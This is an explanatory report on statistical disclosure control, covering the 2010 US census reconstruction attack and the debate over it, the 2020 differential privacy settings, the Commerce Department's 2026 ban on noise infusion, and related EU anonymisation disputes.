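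The think tank CIPL warned in *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026) that European institutions were deciding the same question in three parallel processes that were "not always in step". The courts may have to reconcile them. On 29 September 2026, Google appealed the European Commission's order to share search histories under the DMA, objecting to sharing them "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). It also asked the court to suspend the order, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

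### A numerical limit for health data

The European Medicines Agency's guidance on publishing clinical trial reports advises companies to keep the probability of re-identifying a patient at or below 0.09. This is roughly the chance of picking the right person at random from 11 people who share the same identifying details, such as age, sex and country. Google's groups of 1,000 are about 90 times stricter by this measure, if the attacker ignores the wording of the query.

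A release can be checked against the limit, but the limit covers only the matching of records to people. If all 11 patients in a group have the same diagnosis, an attacker who knows that Anna is among them learns her diagnosis with certainty, without finding out which record is hers. The limit also does not restrict membership inference, although learning that someone took part in a trial for a particular disease can reveal that they have it.

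A regulator could apply the same 9% ceiling to an attacker's belief that Anna is in the data. With δ at zero, the ceiling would allow an ε of up to 2.3 if the attacker started with a belief of 1%, and up to 11.5 if the attacker started at one in a million. An attacker who started at 10% would be above the ceiling before the hospital published anything. A legal limit would therefore have to specify the attacker's starting belief as well as the maximum probability.

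## The dispute over the United States census

American law sets no maximum probability of identification for census data either. Section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would let someone identify "the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual". Nearly everyone is in the census, so this ban protects people's answers more than their membership. The law also leaves open whether a guess about Anna's answers counts as identifying her data if the attacker could have made it without her form.

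These questions became urgent when the Census Bureau attacked its own tables from 2010. It relied on the results when it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Critics have disputed those results ever since. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which includes the Bureau, banned the use of differential privacy.

### Rebuilding records from published tables

The Bureau's main protection in 2010 was swapping, which exchanges the locations of some households before statistics are computed. The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the swapped records, many of them for census blocks, the smallest census areas, which can have just one resident. It assumed that totals reveal less than individual records, so it restricted the records more, releasing only a 10% sample and naming no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

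Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to reconstruct a list of all 308,745,538 people, with each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Every published count is a sum over the unknown records, so the tables form a system of equations, and commercial software can search for a list of people that satisfies it.

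One census block in Yankton, South Dakota, can be reconstructed without software. It had a single resident, and separate tables show that this person was White, male, aged 25 to 29 and not Hispanic. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and only one list of 16 people fits its tables. Anyone who knows the only man in his late sixties on that block can learn his race and ethnicity from the list.

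An attacker can also check, without any secret data, whether a different list of records would match the published tables. For each block, Abowd and colleagues calculated the largest share of records that could differ between two lists that both match the tables. With ages above 21 grouped into ranges, mostly five years wide, that share was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of records could differ.

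This answers most of the objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and each gives people different identities. The objection is stronger for exact ages, because the reconstructed list matched the confidential responses on all five characteristics for only 46.6% of people. With ages grouped, it matched for 91.9%.

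However, the attacker can be certain only about the swapped file, not about what people wrote on their forms. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 74% of the swapped records match the original responses, so the man in the Yankton tables may have lived somewhere else.

### Attaching names, and the objection from chance

Abowd and colleagues next linked the reconstructed records to two databases of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. When a reconstructed record matched a person in the database on block, sex and age, they checked its race and ethnicity against that person's confidential response. One database combined files that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. The other used names and birth dates from the census itself, to represent an attacker with very accurate information.

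With the commercial data, the attack made 166.1 million guesses and got 68.5 million right. With the accurate data, it made 267.8 million and got 208.5 million right. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) reports that an earlier version made about 180 million correct guesses, equal to 58% of the population, and that Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the findings "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

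Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that these totals mean little without a comparison. They simulated random records from national statistics, concluded that chance would produce most of the Bureau's matches, and compared the experiment to a clinical trial with no control group. Francis (2022) argued in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* that someone who always guesses a block's majority race and ethnicity will usually be right, because neighbours often share a race, and that census tables are meant to support that kind of inference.

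Abowd and colleagues then ran the comparison themselves. The table shows the share of race and ethnicity guesses that were correct. The last two rows cover only blocks where just one list of residents fits the published census tables.

| People | Attack | Always guess the block's majority | Guess in proportion to the block's make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
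| Everyone, accurate data | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| People who differ from their block's majority, accurate data | 68.5% | 1.7% | 17.2% |
| Those among them with a unique sex and age group in the block | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The first two rows support the critics. With commercial data, an attacker would have done better by ignoring the reconstruction and always guessing the majority.

The reply from Abowd and colleagues concerns the last two rows. They argue that an attacker's inferences should be compared with what the attacker could infer if the target's own record were missing. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents are White, so a guess that a particular resident is White will probably be right whether or not she returned her form. But if a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident, the tables would show only White people without the Asian resident's record,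 and nobody could correctly guess that resident's race from them. A correct guess therefore depends on that person's own answers. Differential privacy makes the same comparison between neighbouring datasets.

In the last row, the attack made guesses about 2.4 million people and was right for 2.3 million of them. That is less than 1% of the population, too few to have much effect on a national average. The 3.4 million in the paper's abstract is the size of the whole group, including people for whom the attack found no match.

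### Can the attacker tell which guesses are right?

Ruggles also argued that an investigator would give up after realising that most of the reconstructed data are wrong. The claim that most of the data are wrong is truer of exact ages than of grouped ones. The argument also depends on the investigator being unable to tell good records from bad.

Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) showed in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* that an attacker can often tell which reconstructed records are more likely to be correct. They ran a randomised reconstruction many times on an ordinary desktop computer and ranked the candidate records by how often each one appeared. Records near the top of the ranking were more likely to be in the original data. The tests used artificial census records that the Bureau had released while developing its new system.

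Dick and colleagues also addressed the objection about chance. They compared the attack with baselines that guessed records from the make-up of the country, state, county, neighbourhood or block. The attack recovered more true records than every baseline except the block one when it started from random records, and it beat that one too when it started from knowledge of the block. The tables had therefore revealed something about the particular dataset beyond the make-up of the area.

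*An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) reports that the ranking cannot guide an attacker to a person's identity or an unknown attribute. Both findings can be true, because Dick and colleagues rank records without names. An attacker who is sure that a block contains a White woman aged 40 has not identified anyone if several women there fit that description.

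The dispute is therefore about which guesses count. If every correct guess counts, the 2010 tables exposed 208.5 million people, but most of those guesses could have been made without a leak. The attack looks harmless if only the average gain over guessing the majority counts, since it gained 1.3 percentage points with accurate data and lost 4.7 with commercial data. But for the 2.4 million people in the last row, the gain over proportional guessing was 75 points. Title 13 protects "any particular" individual, so a national average is a poor test of whether the Bureau complied.

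The experiment is weaker evidence under a stricter test that counts only guesses the attacker can confirm. Abowd and colleagues calculated the 95% among people whose confidential responses differed from the majority. A real attacker sees only the reconstructed responses, and an unusual record may be there because of a swap. The result for commercial data is similar, at 95.4%, but it covers only people whom the companies had placed in the right block. Only 37% of the commercial records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group, and an attacker would not have known which ones.

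The experiment shows that the tables leaked individual answers, but not how many people an outsider could have identified with confidence in 2010. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a critical history of census confidentiality, points out that nobody has documented a case of an outsider revealing an identified person's response from the decennial census. That is relevant, but a successful attacker would have little reason to announce the attack. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that demographers have admitted that reconstructing records from census tables was common practice.

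### How the Bureau chose the 2020 settings

The Bureau began discussing differential privacy in 2016 and asked data users for comments in July 2018, according to *Equitable differential privacy*. The Bureau later compared several methods by applying them to the 2010 data and repeating the attack. The table gives the results when the attacker has accurate data. It covers the most exposed group, people with a unique sex and age group who differ from their block's majority.

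| Method | Guesses that were right | Accuracy of the published tables |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as in 2010 | 95.2% | the 2010 standard |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 97.4% | similar to 2010 |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 77.9% | far worse than the 2020 method on most statistics |
| The 2020 method | 21.8% | good enough for redrawing voting districts |

Proportional guessing was right 20.2% of the time for this group, so the 2020 method made the attack almost no better than guessing. Swapping half of all homes protected these people much less and damaged the statistics more.

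The Bureau also tested suppression, which withholds risky figures, using rules adapted from the 1980 census. These rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables needed for redistricting, leaving states unable to draw districts of equal population or check them against the Voting Rights Act. The rules also hid only the risky figures themselves, so the Bureau could not prove that nobody would recover them by subtraction.

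A Bureau committee approved the final settings for the main demographic tables on 20 October 2022. Desfontaines writes that the Bureau chose its parameters to make the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not to provide strong provable guarantees. This explains why the formal limits are so loose, with a worst-case advantage of 52 percentage points for the state counts alone. The main evidence that the 2020 method protects people is the failure of one particular attack. That attack was designed for exact tables and did not model the noise, so a better one might succeed more often, though never beyond the formal limits.

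Choosing the parameters also meant deciding how much risk the public should bear. Hart argues in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) that Bureau staff long presented the choice of ε as technical when it was a policy decision. The attack results support Hart's argument, because they could show how each setting affected accuracy and risk but not which combination was acceptable.

### What the 2020 guarantee means for one respondent

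In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Daniel Kifer, Abowd and others who worked for the Bureau or its contractors interpret the formal guarantee. Like Kasiviswanathan and Smith, they compare what an attacker would conclude when the data include a respondent's real record and when a fixed record replaces it.

Their Bayesian reading extends the limits on posterior odds to the kind of noise the Bureau used, which has no fixed maximum ratio. Their frequentist reading is the limit on the power of an attacker's test. At the noise levels Su and colleagues list, a test at the 5% level for whether Jessie's record is in the data has at most 41% power using the state counts and at most 85% using all eight geographical levels.

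Kifer and colleagues add that no single number has to summarise the guarantee, because the protection also depends on what the attacker wants to know. Suppose an attacker knows Jessie's neighbourhood and all her characteristics, and wants to know which of two adjacent blocks she lives in. Her record adds the same amount to every count above block level whichever block she lives in, so only the very noisy block counts can help the attacker. At the same noise levels, the attacker's advantage is below 10 percentage points, compared with about 82 for a test that can use counts at every level.

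### The order of 4 June 2026

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) bans "noise infusion", its term for methods that add random values to data. It covers all official statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which reduces detail by rounding, grouping or using ranges. They may suppress figures only as a last resort.

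The order gives little argument beyond making "accurate and objective information" the Department's primary objective. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy, and calls the change "a positive shift". The Bureau had earlier described differential privacy as "the best science available" for protecting the 2020 census.

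Bureau leaders gave further reasons at a statistics conference on 2 August. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the leaders said noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. Hart records another argument, that people can see the effects of coarsening and suppression and allow for them. Readers can see when a table groups ages or leaves out a town, but Desfontaines argues that differential privacy also made inaccuracy more visible than swapping had, and that this visibility was part of what angered users.

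Some supporters object to the protection itself. The Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, complained that even with a citizenship question, differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026) quotes this complaint and replies that Title 13 requires the Bureau to hide such facts about individuals. Several other leading researchers co-signed the article.

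The Bureau interprets the ban as covering swapping and most synthetic data as well as differential privacy. Swapping was the main method used from 1990 to 2010, and academic critics of the 2020 system had defended it. *It's None of Their Damn Business* argues that the older protections, including swapping, had worked extremely well.

The Bureau still allows some randomness, including probabilistic rounding, though not for the 2030 census. Suppose an agency rounds counts to multiples of five, choosing up or down at random so that the average stays correct. A count of 11 becomes 15 one time in five and 10 otherwise, while a count of 10 always stays 10. Anyone who sees 15 knows for certain that the true count was not 10. The Laplace mechanism, which is banned, never allows that certainty.

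Dwork and her co-signers accuse the Department of acting from political interest and bypassing required procedures. They expect less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection, or both. Desfontaines predicts the same, arguing that usefulness and privacy will still conflict after good tools are removed. The Bureau's tests support this prediction for detailed census tables, where neither suppression nor swapping matched the 2020 method.

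The loss may be smaller for other statistics. BEA previously relied on suppression. *Noise Infusion at BEA* (Bockrath and Yorgason, 2026) describes a plan to replace it with noise from that summer, starting with figures on new foreign investment. After the order, BEA chose aggregation and rounding instead, which it says still lets it publish more than before.

### Exact totals that reveal one respondent

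Coarsening can fail even when every published total covers more than one respondent. In the Economic Innovation Group's *A new threat to economic data*, Nathan Goldschlag gives the example of a county with two breweries. If the government publishes the exact number of brewery workers, each owner can subtract their own staff and learn how many people the other employs.

Dwork and the co-signers extend this example to outsiders who own neither business. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing a figure for any single company would break the law, so the agency groups them in pairs. Suppose it publishes these exact totals, the last of which covers the two companies with publicly traded shares:

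| Group | Companies included | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 20 |
| South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 21 |
| Brewing | both breweries | 23 |
| Bottling | both bottlers | 18 |
| Publicly traded | North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler | 26 |

The first four totals leave the size of the North Bend brewery open, since any number from 2 to 20 would fit. The fifth settles it. Adding the North Bend and publicly traded totals counts the North Bend brewery twice and each bottler once. Subtracting the bottling total removes the bottlers:

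(20 + 26 − 18) / 2 = 14.

The North Bend brewery has 14 workers, and subtraction gives the other three companies' counts: 6 at the North Bend bottler, 9 at the South Bend brewery and 12 at the South Bend bottler. No total was unsafe on its own. The same kind of arithmetic was used on a much larger scale to reconstruct the 2010 census.

Rounding helps only partly. If the agency rounds every total to the nearest five, it publishes 20, 20, 25, 20 and 25. An outsider can combine the five ranges to work out that the North Bend brewery must have between 12 and 15 workers. Wider rounding would hide more, but each additional table could narrow the range again, and there is no privacy budget to measure how much the tables reveal together.

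### The position in December 2026

The order cannot override Title 13, because it includes a clause against reading it in conflict with any law. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said in August that the Bureau still interprets Title 13 as forbidding the publication of data that would permit re-identification, including through reconstruction. The Bureau plans to assess the risk of each product separately, but according to Hart, it has not explained how.

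The method used to measure disclosure risk will largely determine what the Bureau can publish. If it measures an attack's average gain over guessing the majority, exact block tables like those of 2010 could pass. If it counts people whose answers an attacker could learn only because their own forms went into the tables, the tables would fail, and without noise or swapping the Bureau would have to remove much of the local detail. The last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. According to Jarosz and colleagues, it had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block-level figures only for some areas.

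The effects have already reached other products. On 4 August the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. It will phase out noise in the survey's five-year results, and the first fully compliant release will cover the five years to 2029. Some employment statistics will keep their noise for now because agreements with about a dozen states require it. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to release trial data in 2027 and use the feedback to make decisions in 2028.

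The 2030 plans are also part of a wider political dispute. Hardy's *Counted* (2026) reports that the White House budget office was reviewing a citizenship question and changes to the collection of race and ethnicity data, with public comments due by 13 October. Jarosz and colleagues describe leaked documents that cite the order as a reason to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the main census form.

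The order appears to be still in force and unchallenged in court. A separate lawsuit in Florida challenges two methods the Bureau used in the 2020 census, including how it filled in missing data on group housing. In *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Third Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in March, the government argued that the plaintiffs had sued years too late.
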